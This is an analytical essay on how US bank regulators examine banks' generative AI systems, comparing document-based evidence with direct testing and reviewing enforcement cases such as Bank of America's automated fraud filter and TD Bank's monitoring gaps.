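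If reviewers approve 99.9% of an agent's decisions, the agent may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The bank could find out which by adding some deliberately wrong decisions to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. An examiner who asked for this test would get much better evidence than the approval rate provides.

The OCC says some established model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring generative AI systems. A bank may adapt the scope and frequency of this work to how quickly a system changes, how much its answers vary and how much it relies on a vendor. Banks may therefore choose to apply some of what the agencies excluded in footnote 3 of SR 26-2.

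Data governance covers the data an AI system creates as well as the data the bank puts in, and the OCC includes prompts, outputs, logs and users' feedback. What an examiner can later trace depends largely on whether the bank keeps these records. Without a log, nobody can establish what a chatbot told a customer in March, and asking it the same question in June may produce a different answer. The privacy component can conflict with keeping records, because it covers collecting less personal data and deleting it sooner. A bank might have good privacy reasons for keeping conversations for only 30 days, but an examiner who arrives once every 12 or 18 months would then find very few of them.

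The OCC assesses compliance under existing law, since using AI changes none of a bank's obligations, but it recognises that AI's complexity, opacity and speed can make violations harder to detect. According to the cybersecurity component, every tool an AI agent can use gives an attacker another way in. An examiner who reviews an agent's permissions therefore learns what harm the agent could do by mistake and what harm an attacker could do through it.

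For resilience, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system and continue the work. The OCC extends this to outside agents that reach a bank through the bank's own channels, such as a customer's AI assistant that logs in to pay a bill. The bank didn't choose that assistant and can't inspect it, so it can only control what the assistant can do after logging in.

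### Testing, monitoring and audit

The assurance pillar is the most relevant to whether examinations test how a system behaves. The OCC describes it as providing evidence that "controls continue to operate effectively". It includes testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit with independent challenge. Testing controls only partly overlaps with testing behaviour. For example, a test can confirm that a chatbot's filter still blocks questions about tax without checking whether the chatbot's answers about fees are right.

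According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's position is that the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. This is reasonable, since a memo drafter needs less testing than a refund agent, but it leaves a bank a lot of room to argue that a modest test was enough. Although SR 11-7 called for independent validation of every model, the degree of independence may now vary for a language model.

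Performance monitoring, which the OCC puts under the oversight pillar, is the topic closest to what happens to customers. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Averages can hide such events. An assistant that answers 50,000 questions a month with 99.9% accuracy still gives 50 wrong answers. The bank may reasonably tolerate them if they are scattered among trivial subjects, but at the same accuracy rate it has a consumer protection problem if all 50 give the wrong deadline for disputing a charge.

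In the framework's introduction and its definitions of the pillars, the OCC describes the bank as doing the testing and monitoring and the examiner as judging whether the bank has done enough. The OCC neither tells examiners there to run a bank's AI system themselves nor forbids it, and in its general handbook it already asks them to perform independent tests in proportion to risk. An examiner could cite the handbook to put 200 questions to a chatbot, but would have to decide alone which questions to ask and how many errors were too many.

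### The Federal Reserve and the FDIC

The Federal Reserve's public comments resemble the OCC's ideas about proportion more than a list of questions. Michelle Bowman argued in July that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported that she was also working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation. Both her argument and the OCC's instruction to tailor examinations depend on someone correctly identifying which uses are low-risk.

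Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC may also encounter the CSBS questions, because they and the states share the job of examining state-chartered banks. Agencies also train examiners together through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), where federal and state supervisors set common standards. The council has reported several training opportunities on AI, including at its annual conference for information technology examiners, according to Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Training could substantially change the questions examiners think to ask, especially if it includes practice on a working system.

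### The questions by kind of evidence

All seven subjects in the Reuters report have counterparts among the sixteen components of the OCC's framework. This makes the report more credible, though these are also standard concerns about any bank technology. The table matches each item to the kind of evidence a bank would most naturally provide in reply.

| Kind of evidence | Subjects in the Reuters report | Components of the OCC framework | Total |
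|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Map of AI uses; limits on the system; data access; vendors and subcontractors; fallback plans | Purpose and permitted use; risk classification; governance; model risk; data governance; privacy; compliance; vendor risk; testing; documentation and auditability; reporting | 16 |
| Proof that a control operated | Human review; shutdown switches | Human oversight; operational resilience; cybersecurity; internal audit and independent challenge | 6 |
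| Records of outcomes | None | Performance monitoring | 1 |
| Direct tests by the supervisor | None | None | 0 |

The document requests in the CSBS framework belong in the first row by their nature, but the right row for its questions depends on which answers examiners accept.

Testing's place in the first row is the most doubtful. It is there because the examiner would normally receive a report from the bank or its vendor, even though that report may describe a behavioural test. Model risk is there for the same reason, although a validation report could include thousands of marked answers. An examiner who read both reports critically and asked to see the questions and the failures would be doing much more than checking that the documents exist.

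Six other items could move down the table if the examiner pressed for records. A log of blocked actions would show that limits on a system had worked. Access logs could show that data access controls had worked, a drill could test fallback plans, and a complete trail of past decisions could serve as proof for documentation and auditability. Compliance and internal reporting might produce records of outcomes, such as violations, incidents and payments to customers whom the bank had wronged. If all six items moved, 10 items would call for documents, 10 for proof that a control operated and 3 for records of outcomes. A lenient examiner could accept documents for all 23 items, including a monitoring plan in place of monitoring results.

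The last row is zero under either reading because each of the 23 items is something the bank has or does. This does not prove that examiners never try a system themselves. The totals also don't measure how examiners spend their time, since an examiner could spend a week on testing and ten minutes on governance.

### Answers to the question about a shutdown switch

Evidence about a bank's shutdown switch can vary widely in strength. The weakest is a banker's assurance that the switch exists, and surveys can collect only such assurances. Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 banking professionals about shutdown switches. Their responses indicate how banks could answer an examiner, but they can't establish that any of the switches work. Wolters Kluwer also sells compliance products, so it has a commercial interest in banks' worries about the subject.

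A written procedure is a little better as evidence that the bank can stop the system, particularly if it lists who may do so and how to reach them at night. The record of a drill is better still, because it can include how long the shutdown took and what went wrong. An examiner could also ask to watch the bank stop the system or a copy of it. That would test the switch directly, though it wouldn't test the quality of the system's answers.

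For a chatbot, a successful drill may just mean that customers see a message asking them to call. An agent that moves money is harder to stop because it may already have sent instructions to other software, which will carry them out after the agent has gone offline. A useful drill would have to check what happened to the queued payments and whether enough employees still knew how to process them by hand.

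## What regulators have penalised when automated systems went wrong

Regulators do not appear to have issued a public order against a US bank over generative AI. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Financial Services* (Stapleton and Bomberger, 2026) surveys recent enforcement and describes no such case. The survey came out in the spring and is not a complete search of the agencies' orders, so it may have missed an older order or come out before a newer one. A lack of orders would not be surprising, because examiners began asking about generative AI only recently and the OCC usually tries milder measures first.

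The closest cases involve older kinds of automation. Four ended in penalties, and in a fifth the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. Two of the companies, Hello Digit and Earnest, were not banks, so their cases are better evidence of what the law forbids than of what bank examiners look for.

### Broken promises and skipped investigations

Hello Digit sold a savings app for $5 a month. Its algorithm analysed each customer's checking account, decided how much the customer could save and when, and moved the money automatically. The company promised never to transfer more than a customer could afford and to reimburse any overdraft fees. In August 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the app routinely caused overdrafts and that the company often refused to pay customers back. Hello Digit received complaints about overdrafts every day, and nearly 70,000 requests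 for reimbursement from 2017 onwards. It had to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers it had refused to reimburse (CFPB, *Hello Digit, LLC*, 2022).

The CFPB charged the company with deception, which it could prove by comparing the company's promises with what happened to customers' accounts, without explaining why the algorithm misjudged them. The Federal Trade Commission brought a similar case in 2025 against Cleo AI, a cash-advance app. Cleo used AI to score applicants, but the FTC objected to what Cleo had told customers about the size and speed of its advances, as Stapleton and Bomberger describe. Cleo agreed to pay $17 million. A bank whose chatbot gave customers the wrong deadline for disputing a charge could face a similar case, and the chat logs might be most of the evidence.

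The case against Bank of America concerned its duty under federal law to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised electronic payment. The bank issued prepaid debit cards for unemployment benefits in 12 states. Until September 2020, its employees could check a disputed payment against the customer's location, watch footage from the cash machine or call the customer. Claims surged during the pandemic, partly because of fraud, and the bank replaced these steps with an automated filter that checked for three indicators. The bank rejected any claim that met at least one of them and usually froze the customer's account.

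The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) reports that the bank rejected about 188,000 claims on the filter's result alone between September 2020 and June 2021. The bank also ran the filter on claims it had already investigated and paid, and took back the money for more than 11,000 of them. Customers lost access to their benefits for weeks or months, and some faced eviction or had their cars repossessed. To unfreeze an account, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's unemployment agency, which in August 2020 was resolving 1% of the calls it received.

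The filter mostly did what the bank had designed it to do. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that to establish fraud it would have to review specific accounts in detail, which the volume of claims made "unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would reject some valid claims. The CFPB did not need to calculate the filter's error rate, because the bank had a duty to investigate even claims that turned out to be false.

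The CFPB fined the bank $100 million and barred it from rejecting these customers' claims, or freezing their accounts, solely because of an automated fraud filter. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. If a language model read all the bank's records on a claim and wrote a reasoned decision, a regulator would face the harder question of whether that was a reasonable investigation. To answer it, the regulator would need to know how well the model judged claims.

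On the same day, the OCC (2022) fined the bank $125 million for the same conduct. It also charged unfair or deceptive practices, but its order dealt more with how the bank was run than the other agency's did. The OCC found faults in the bank's operational processes, risk management and internal controls, and required it to improve its oversight of the card programme and its management of complaints across the company.

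### Credit decisions and the duty to test them

The Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations comes closest to penalising a company for not knowing how its system behaved. Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that the company had never tested its underwriting models for disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to.

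One of Earnest's models included the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this variable made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. Earnest had stopped using the variable in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement. Until June 2023, it also automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card. The settlement calls all of these systems artificial intelligence, but the model with the college variable was a scorecard, and people had chosen its variables and weights.

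Earnest also gave some applicants wrong or vague reasons for rejecting them, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Employees picked reasons from a menu that at times left out factors the models used, such as the applicant's college. The company later used a model to generate the reasons, but that model sometimes produced none. An employee then had to give a reason without knowing why the underwriting model had rejected the applicant. A language model could always write a plausible reason, so a bank that used one for this would need to check its reasons against the factors that had lowered the score.

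Earnest's policy called for its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair lending rules, but the officer never received one. An examiner who read only the policy would not have learned that this control had never operated.

The state alleged that failing to test the models and failing to follow such policies could each be unlawful even without the other violations. Earnest denied all the allegations and settled, so no court ruled on that theory. The settlement requires the company to test its underwriting models every year and to define events that require extra tests, which may include model updates.

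A similar federal case has become less likely. The CFPB removed disparate impact from its main credit discrimination rule in April 2026, according to Ncontracts' *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026). But an Illinois law will apply disparate impact to lenders from January 2027.

New York's inquiry into Apple Card found no unlawful discrimination. In November 2019, a software entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, and the complaint spread widely. The state's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its March 2021 report did, however, criticise the bank's customer service and transparency. The complaint was a good reason to investigate, but the regulator needed records of outcomes across many applicants to judge whether the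 lending was lawful.

### TD Bank's monitoring system

By far the largest penalties concerned a system that did not monitor most of a bank's transactions. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and large banks use software that alerts an analyst when a transaction matches one of a set of rules. From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank's system left out 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024). Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023.

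TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). This included more than $1.8 billion in criminal penalties. The OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a further civil penalty of $450 million. Some payments counted towards more than one agency's penalty. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) also barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of September 2024. If the bank misses the deadline for fixing its faults, the OCC may require it to shrink by up to 7% a year.

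The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, describes elements of the bank's programme that "appeared adequate on paper", including a qualified officer in charge, written policies and some working controls.

The bank's 2017 review of its monitoring correctly reported that the system did not cover domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries payroll deposits and automatic bill payments. Later reviews wrongly reported that the system covered ACH payments, when it covered only the small share that were international. The error lasted for years because the bank never tested which payments the system screened, according to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting law.

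That test would have been easy, because the system lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH payments. An employee who checked whether the system could screen one randomly chosen domestic ACH payment would have had a 98% chance of exposing the gap. Checking two would have raised the chance to more than 99.9%. Chatbots usually give wrong answers much less often, so a similar spot check would be far less likely to find one.

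The bank had also commissioned validations of the system. One in 2015 found that the bank's method of adjusting the scenarios was statistically inadequate. Another in 2017 found that the bank's categories of laundering were too broad to show whether the scenarios covered its risks, and recommended focusing on catching real cases as well as avoiding false alarms. As FinCEN describes them, both findings were about method, and neither identified the missing payment types. The bank took years to complete the reviews meant to address the 2017 criticism.

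The bank's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, was also weak. One scenario raised an alert if an account received at least $10,000 in two or more transfers within five business days. But the bank limited Zelle transfers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, so a customer sending money to another account could trigger the alert only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. The bank repeatedly cited such scenarios to at least one regulator as examples of its Zelle monitoring, without mentioning the thresholds. An examiner who asked for the thresholds and compared them with the limits could have found this problem without running the software.

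The case has an unusual legal basis, the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to have a programme against money laundering, with internal controls, training and independent testing. Poor governance can therefore be a violation even if the government doesn't prove that anyone laundered money. No comparable federal statute requires a bank to have a testing programme for its chatbots.

### What the charges rested on and who found the faults

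The table compares the five cases by what the regulator found or alleged. "Not stated" means the regulator did not explain in its published findings what prompted the inquiry.

| Case | Harm | Broken legal duty | Poor governance | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Digit, 2022 | Overdraft fees | Ban on deception | Not part of the charge | Not stated; customers complained daily |
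| Bank of America, 2022 | Lost access to benefits | Duty to investigate; bans on unfair and abusive acts | Weak risk management and controls | Not stated; some complaints reached executives through politicians, lawyers or the media |
| TD Bank, 2024 | Money laundering | Duty to run a programme and file reports | Weak controls, testing and staffing | Regulators, internal auditors and law enforcement, over about a decade |
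| Earnest, 2025 | Worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants | Laws on credit discrimination and rejection notices | No tests for disparate impact; policies not followed | Not stated |
| Apple Card, 2021 | No unlawful discrimination found | No fair lending violation found | Criticism of customer service and transparency | A complaint on social media |

In all four penalised cases, the regulator cited both harm and a broken legal duty. In three of them it also cited poor governance, but never as the only ground. TD Bank's case is harder to classify because the bank's poor governance itself broke a duty under the Bank Secrecy Act.

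There is less evidence about how the faults came to light. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* attributes the findings to an investigation but does not explain what started it. Complaints likely exposed the problems at Bank of America and Hello Digit, since there were many, but an examination could have found the problems first. There isn't enough evidence to guess how the faults at Earnest were discovered.

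Only TD Bank's case includes a detailed history, which shows examiners raising problems several times. In 2013, the OCC found that the bank needed procedures for adding scenarios as risks changed. In 2018, it criticised long delays in the bank's monitoring technology, according to the Department of Justice. A regulator later identified the gap in ACH monitoring. But the bank did not report one of the laundering networks until law enforcement alerted it in April 2022, by which time the network had moved nearly $120 million through its accounts.

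None of the companies is known to have reported its own fault. TD Bank did not voluntarily disclose its wrongdoing, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). From August 2023, its executives received at least four presentations that compared the old monitoring system with its replacement. One showed that the new system would cover $220 billion more in transactions each month. FinCEN found that the bank did not tell its regulators and began to reduce the risk only after one of them learned of the gap.

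### Why public orders over-represent harm

Examiners may find mostly poor governance and deal with it privately, so these public cases can't show whether regulators act only after an automated system has hurt someone. Suppose examiners found 1,000 faults in banks' automated systems, of which 900 were poor governance alone and 100 had also harmed customers. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second led to public orders, there would be 9 orders about governance and 20 about harm. About 69% of the orders would involve harm, although only 10% of the faults did. These numbers are invented, but public orders would overstate the share of faults that involve harm whenever harmful faults were more likely to lead to an order.

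The choice of agency adds to the distortion. The CFPB and state attorneys general mainly enforce consumer protection laws, so their cases tend to begin with an injured customer or a broken rule. The OCC can act before anyone is hurt, but usually does so confidentially. CFPB examiners have also tested lenders' credit models themselves and published some of their findings without naming the lenders.

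TD Bank offers a rare check on this explanation, because prosecutors published part of its supervisory history. In 2018 the OCC criticised the bank's planning and delays, and the bank's internal auditors had raised similar concerns. Governance findings like these seldom become public, but these came out in the criminal case about six years later. They show that examiners do make such findings about automated systems, at least at a bank with very serious problems. One extreme case can't show how often they do so elsewhere, or whether they have made any about generative AI.

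The cases therefore support only the conclusion that harm or a broken law makes a public penalty much more likely. New limits on enforcement in 2025 and 2026 may make public orders even rarer. According to Ncontracts, the CFPB has also stopped publishing customers' written accounts of their complaints, which outsiders could use to spot faults themselves. Examiners can still see the full complaint data.

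## The view that existing supervision can reach how AI behaves

Many supervisors and bankers think examiners already have the means to find out how a generative AI system behaves. Officials from the Federal Reserve and the OCC made this argument in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when they warned that a bank using AI could violate existing rules even without guidance specific to AI. "There's a lot of existing guidance," said Kevin Greenfield, a deputy comptroller at the OCC, as PYMNTS reported.

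The OCC took a similar position in November 2026, when it told examiners not to treat super intelligence (SI), its new term for AI, as a separate risk. It wrote that SI can "introduce, amplify or modify risk in existing risk categories". Under that approach, a chatbot that misstates a fee would be a compliance problem, and an agent that sends a payment twice would be an operational one. Examiners have dealt with both kinds of problem for decades. According to Newsroom America, the OCC also pointed to banks' long history of using new technologies.

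In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker accepted that recent federal guidance had stopped short of setting rules for banks' use of AI, but argued that examiners already had some tools to make sure the systems operate safely. Harker was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 and is now a professor at the Wharton School, according to American Banker's *Patrick T. Harker*. The regional reserve banks employ most of the Federal Reserve's examiners, so his experience makes him a good judge of what examiners can do with ordinary bank technology, although ChatGPT appeared only in the last third of his term.

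Banks' trade groups mostly agree that existing supervision can reach how AI behaves. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House's science office that the federal framework was "well-positioned to accommodate AI". The association argued in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* that guidance on model risk and vendors still raises "the right basic questions", such as how a bank tests a model and who is accountable for it. Banks have an interest in this conclusion, since new rules would cost them money.

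### From responsibility to testing

This view starts from the premise that a bank is responsible for what its systems do. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that a bank could not excuse discrimination by blaming another company's tool. "The banks are responsible for ensuring compliance with the law," he said in American Banker's *Regulators say they have the tools to address AI risks*. He added that when examiners assess how well a bank serves its local communities, they don't distinguish among the reasons for weaknesses in its fair lending programme. By that reasoning, examiners would treat a biased vendor model no more leniently than a biased loan officer.

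This responsibility means an examiner often doesn't need to understand the model. If a chatbot tells customers they have 30 days to report an error on a bank statement when the law gives them 60, the examiner only has to compare the answer with the law. The CFPB's case against Hello Digit worked much the same way.

A bank that is responsible for a system's results has a reason, and some obligation, to test the system before customers use it. Federal safety and soundness standards from 1995 call for banks to have an internal audit system that provides for adequate testing and review of information systems, such as chatbots. Open Banker, a newsletter on financial policy, points out that the first footnote of SR 26-2 refers to the current safety and soundness rules.

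But "adequate" is a vague standard. The 1995 text doesn't specify how many questions a bank should put to a chatbot or what error rate is too high. SR 11-7 was more detailed about testing, but the agencies have withdrawn it. An examiner can therefore be fairly confident in criticising a bank that did no testing, but much less confident in criticising one that tested a little.

### How an examiner can test the bank's testing

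Supporters of this view think examiners can judge whether a bank's tests are trustworthy without repeating them. Examiners already make this kind of judgment about loans by rereading a sample of files and deciding whether the bank graded each loan correctly. If the grades are right, examiners can rely more on the bank's figures for the rest of the portfolio.

Suppose a bank put 2,000 questions to its chatbot before launch and marked 1,980 of the answers correct. An examiner could draw 100 of those 1,980 at random and mark them again, which would take less than half a day at two minutes each. If the bank's markers had wrongly passed 5% of the 1,980, the sample would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one mistake. If they had wrongly passed 1%, the chance would be about 64%. The check would therefore probably expose careless marking, but it could easily miss a few errors on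 one important subject.

The examiner could then check whether the bank corrected each of the 20 answers it marked wrong. For each one, someone should have changed the chatbot's instructions or documents and asked the question again. If the bank launched the chatbot with half the errors uncorrected, its reviewers probably lacked the influence that effective challenge requires.

Examiners can use interviews to learn what the file leaves out. The examiner could ask the person who wrote the test questions where they came from, and ask the markers which answers they disagreed about. A tester who did the work can usually describe a surprising failure without looking it up. The examiner could also compare the test questions with a month of real conversations. If a fifth of customers ask about disputed charges but only three of the 2,000 test questions cover them, the error rate is little guide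 to the answers those customers will get.

This would reach the chatbot's behaviour, because the examiner would judge its actual answers. It would still not be a direct test, because the bank chose the questions and recorded the replies. The examiner could mostly fix this by giving the bank 50 new questions and watching an employee enter them.

### Why a document can be strong evidence

An examiner can check a test report against records that other people made for other reasons. If a bank reports running 2,000 questions in March, the chatbot's log should contain them. Vendors often charge by the amount of text a model processes, so the March invoice should include the extra use. Marking 2,000 answers at two minutes each takes about 67 hours, and a manager should remember approving that time. A bank that invented the test would have to falsify several records and rely on several employees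 to give the same false account.

The employees would also risk prison. Under federal criminal law, the maximum sentence is five years for corruptly obstructing a federal agency's examination of a bank and 30 years for making a false entry in a bank's records to deceive an examiner. A vendor faces no comparable risk over a sales brochure, so an examiner has good reason to trust a signed test report more, even if both give the same error rate.

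These penalties deter lies better than they deter mistakes or selective answers. The threat of prison does little to correct a statement that its author believes, such as the claim in TD Bank's reviews that its monitoring covered ACH payments. The threat also did not lead the bank to volunteer the thresholds that weakened its Zelle monitoring. An examiner needs to know the subject well enough to ask for the detail that would expose such an omission.

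### Consequence and technology-neutral rules

Examiners can't study every AI tool this closely. The OCC wants them to choose more by how much harm a failure could do than by how advanced the technology is. For community banks, it also wants the work to suit the bank's size and complexity. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) similarly proposed asking, for each use, whether the bank will rely on the AI for material tasks, how many employees can use it, and whether it directly affects customers, as in credit decisions. A simple customer-service chatbot would get a close look because it directly affects customers, while an advanced tool that summarises meetings for a few managers would not.

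The method is sensible as long as the bank ranks its uses honestly. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, advised banks to write down their criteria before classifying anything, so they can defend the result to an examiner. He said the resulting document "unlocks the lighter touch" and thought a well-prepared bank could produce it in a day, which is very little work for something that could spare a system from close examination.

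Supporters also argue that rules written around conduct last longer than rules written around a technology. Congress created the duty to investigate disputed electronic payments in 1978, and in 2022 the CFPB applied it to Bank of America's automated filter without amending it. The duty would also apply to a language model that rejected the same claims. SR 26-2, by contrast, defines its scope by technology, and a special regime for AI would give banks a reason to call their systems something else. Bowman similarly argued in November 2024 against regulating AI as a category, according to American Banker's *Bank regulators have concepts of a plan to deal with AI*.

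Neutral rules can still lead supervisors to put a new thing in an old category where it doesn't belong. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, gave the AAA credit rating as an example. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators and investors treated ordinary corporate bonds and complicated securities built from mortgage debt as "close enough" to share the top rating. The rule that AAA meant low risk caused trouble because it treated both the same way. An examiner who treats a language model as ordinary vendor software could make a similar mistake by assuming that the model will behave next month as it did in the test.

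### What supporters concede

Bowman accepts much of this argument but doubts that the current guidance is good enough. In November 2024 she asked, "Are the existing frameworks sufficient?", according to the text published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. About a year and a half later, she said that regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future". She also left open in that speech how guidance on vendors should treat AI tools and which parts of model risk management should apply to AI. By then the Federal Reserve's supervisors had nearly a decade of experience monitoring banks' use of AI.

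Bowman also disagrees with some other supporters about which tools to reuse. Meghji told banks in July 2026 to extend SR 11-7 to their riskiest AI systems, three months after the agencies had withdrawn it. Bowman thinks supervisors had already stretched that guidance "beyond its original purpose", but she has said little about what should replace it for generative AI. An essay in American Banker supported removing a framework that doesn't fit but warned against removing one without a replacement.

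Bowman's speeches in July were mostly about keeping supervision light. She said practices suited to large banks with complex AI are "not appropriate for smaller institutions with less complex AI uses" (quoted in ICBA, *Fed's Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk*, 2026). She was presenting a draft report on sound practices for AI from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, and expected it to be final later in the year (Bowman, *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A week later she argued that supervision should not hinder banks' use of AI, because it can help more people get financial services (PYMNTS, *Fed's Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion*). In *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, she described the job as providing clarity and flexibility "within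 appropriate guardrails".

Small banks don't always use AI in simple ways, though. A bank with $2 billion in assets can buy a refund-issuing agent from the same vendor as a bank a hundred times larger, and a wrong answer harms the customer equally at either bank. Bowman's wording allows for this because it applies only to small banks whose AI uses are also simple.

Other concessions concern the technology itself. Meghji said model risk practice has trouble with outputs that vary, models the bank didn't train, and vendors' continuous updates. He proposed documenting each gap along with the control that compensates for it. The OCC's framework is meant to change as "supervisory understanding" matures, which implies that this understanding is still incomplete. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of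 England, said circuit breakers might be needed to let firms halt AI-driven activity.

Barr was confident about discrimination law. He worried more about many banks relying on the same few generative models. If the models react to news in the same way, banks could all sell the same assets at once. Each bank's tests might look fine, so an examiner who checks one bank at a time could miss the danger.

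### The facts the argument needs

The argument fails at any bank that doesn't test how its systems behave. An examiner can criticise the bank for not testing, but has no test results that show how the systems behave. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had not done this kind of testing.

The people who check the tests must also be independent enough to report bad news. Xiao (2026) reports in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers warned that the United States was substituting internal auditors for supervisors and that this could compromise independence. If examiners relied on the auditors, the auditors on the bank's validators, and the validators on the vendor's own test results, all four groups could approve a chatbot that only the vendor had tested.

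Examiners need enough time and knowledge to challenge a test, and bankers need to be willing to talk to them. The OCC has more than 2,500 examiners, but most of their work has nothing to do with AI. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by June 2026 regulators were raising AI in every routine examination, which leaves the few specialists less time for each one. Bowman herself asked whether bankers are comfortable discussing new technologies with supervisors. If they aren't, examiners will learn much less from interviews.

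Finally, an examiner who finds a poor test must be able to get it improved. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. Bowman has said that the Federal Reserve is giving priority to the problems that cause banks to fail. A chatbot's wrong answers about fees will rarely cause a bank to fail. An examiner at a national bank who found a badly tested chatbot but no broken law and no likely financial harm could offer only an observation, unless the weakness justified a notice of deficiency.

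## The view that examinations check paperwork more than behaviour

Critics of bank examinations think an examiner typically reads the policy, the inventory and the sign-offs, finds them in order and leaves without learning how the bank's chatbot behaves. Banks' trade groups and people who want stricter oversight both hold this view, but the trade groups want examiners to spend less time on process, while the others want somebody to examine the systems more closely.

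### The banks' complaint and their remedy

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, makes the fullest version of the banks' complaint in *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024), which has a section titled "The Triumph of Process Over Substance". In a Federal Reserve report from November 2022, governance and controls accounted for more than 75% of the open findings at large banks. By May 2024, the Federal Reserve rated only a third of large banks as well managed, while describing the banking system as sound in the same report. The institute found this absurd, and it also blamed examiners' attention to process for their failure to prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

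Examinations do involve a lot of paperwork. M&T Bank went through 27 examinations by six agencies in 2016, according to a shareholder letter that the institute quotes. The bank answered some 3,700 requests with more than 325,000 pages, or roughly 12,000 pages per examination. These figures show how much examiners asked for but not how they used it. Some of the pages may have been loan files or transaction records, which are evidence of what the bank did as well as what it intended.

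The institute's most relevant claim for AI concerns money laundering. It argues that advanced techniques catch more financial crime, but that examiners prefer laborious manual reviews because these come with written procedures and a clear audit trail. If so, a bank whose language model caught more launderers could have a harder examination than one whose analysts reviewed cases by hand. The institute has an interest in making this claim, which is hard to check because examinations are confidential.

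As a remedy, the institute proposed smaller examination teams, no separate rating for management, and MRAs only for problems that threaten a bank's finances. It wanted examiners to concentrate on financial risk and leave IT systems alone. Regulators have since adopted much of this. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve told its supervisory staff to avoid "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" that pose no material risk to a bank. The Independent reported that banks could also certify for themselves that they had dealt with certain issues. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bank Exam Changes Spell Biggest Overhaul Since 2008 Crisis* (2025) reported that all three federal agencies were narrowing their examinations in this way, and noted concerns that dangers would build up unseen.

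TD Bank's case supports the complaint about process, because parts of the bank's programme looked adequate on paper, but it also raises a problem for this remedy. The worst fault was in the monitoring software, and examiners would have been less likely to find it if they had not examined IT systems.

The trade groups take a slightly different position on AI. In a July letter to the Financial Stability Board, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) opposed AI checklists and "exhaustive inventories and static documentation rules". They argued that vendors now put AI into so many products that no bank can track every instance. They also called traditional validation ineffective for systems that can give different outputs for the same input. They said banks instead set performance measures for each use, and often have other AI tools monitor everything an agent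 does rather than have people review a sample. They wanted regulators to focus on "actual outcomes".

This brings the banks close to their critics on what counts as good evidence. If a bank does monitor all of an agent's activity, an examiner could ask for the resulting records of outcomes. The examiner would still need to know how often the monitoring tool was wrong, especially if it ran on the same language model as the agent. But the 2024 remedy would discourage examiners from asking for those records, because a chatbot is an IT system and its wrong answers about fees seldom threaten a bank's finances. An examiner who followed both pieces of advice might therefore review neither the paperwork nor the outcomes.

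### Calls for a closer look

The people who want closer scrutiny of AI are less organised than the banks, and few of their proposals concern bank examiners directly. Axios reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House's science office to require independent audits of high-risk AI systems, including those used in lending. Auditors could do this without any change to bank examinations.

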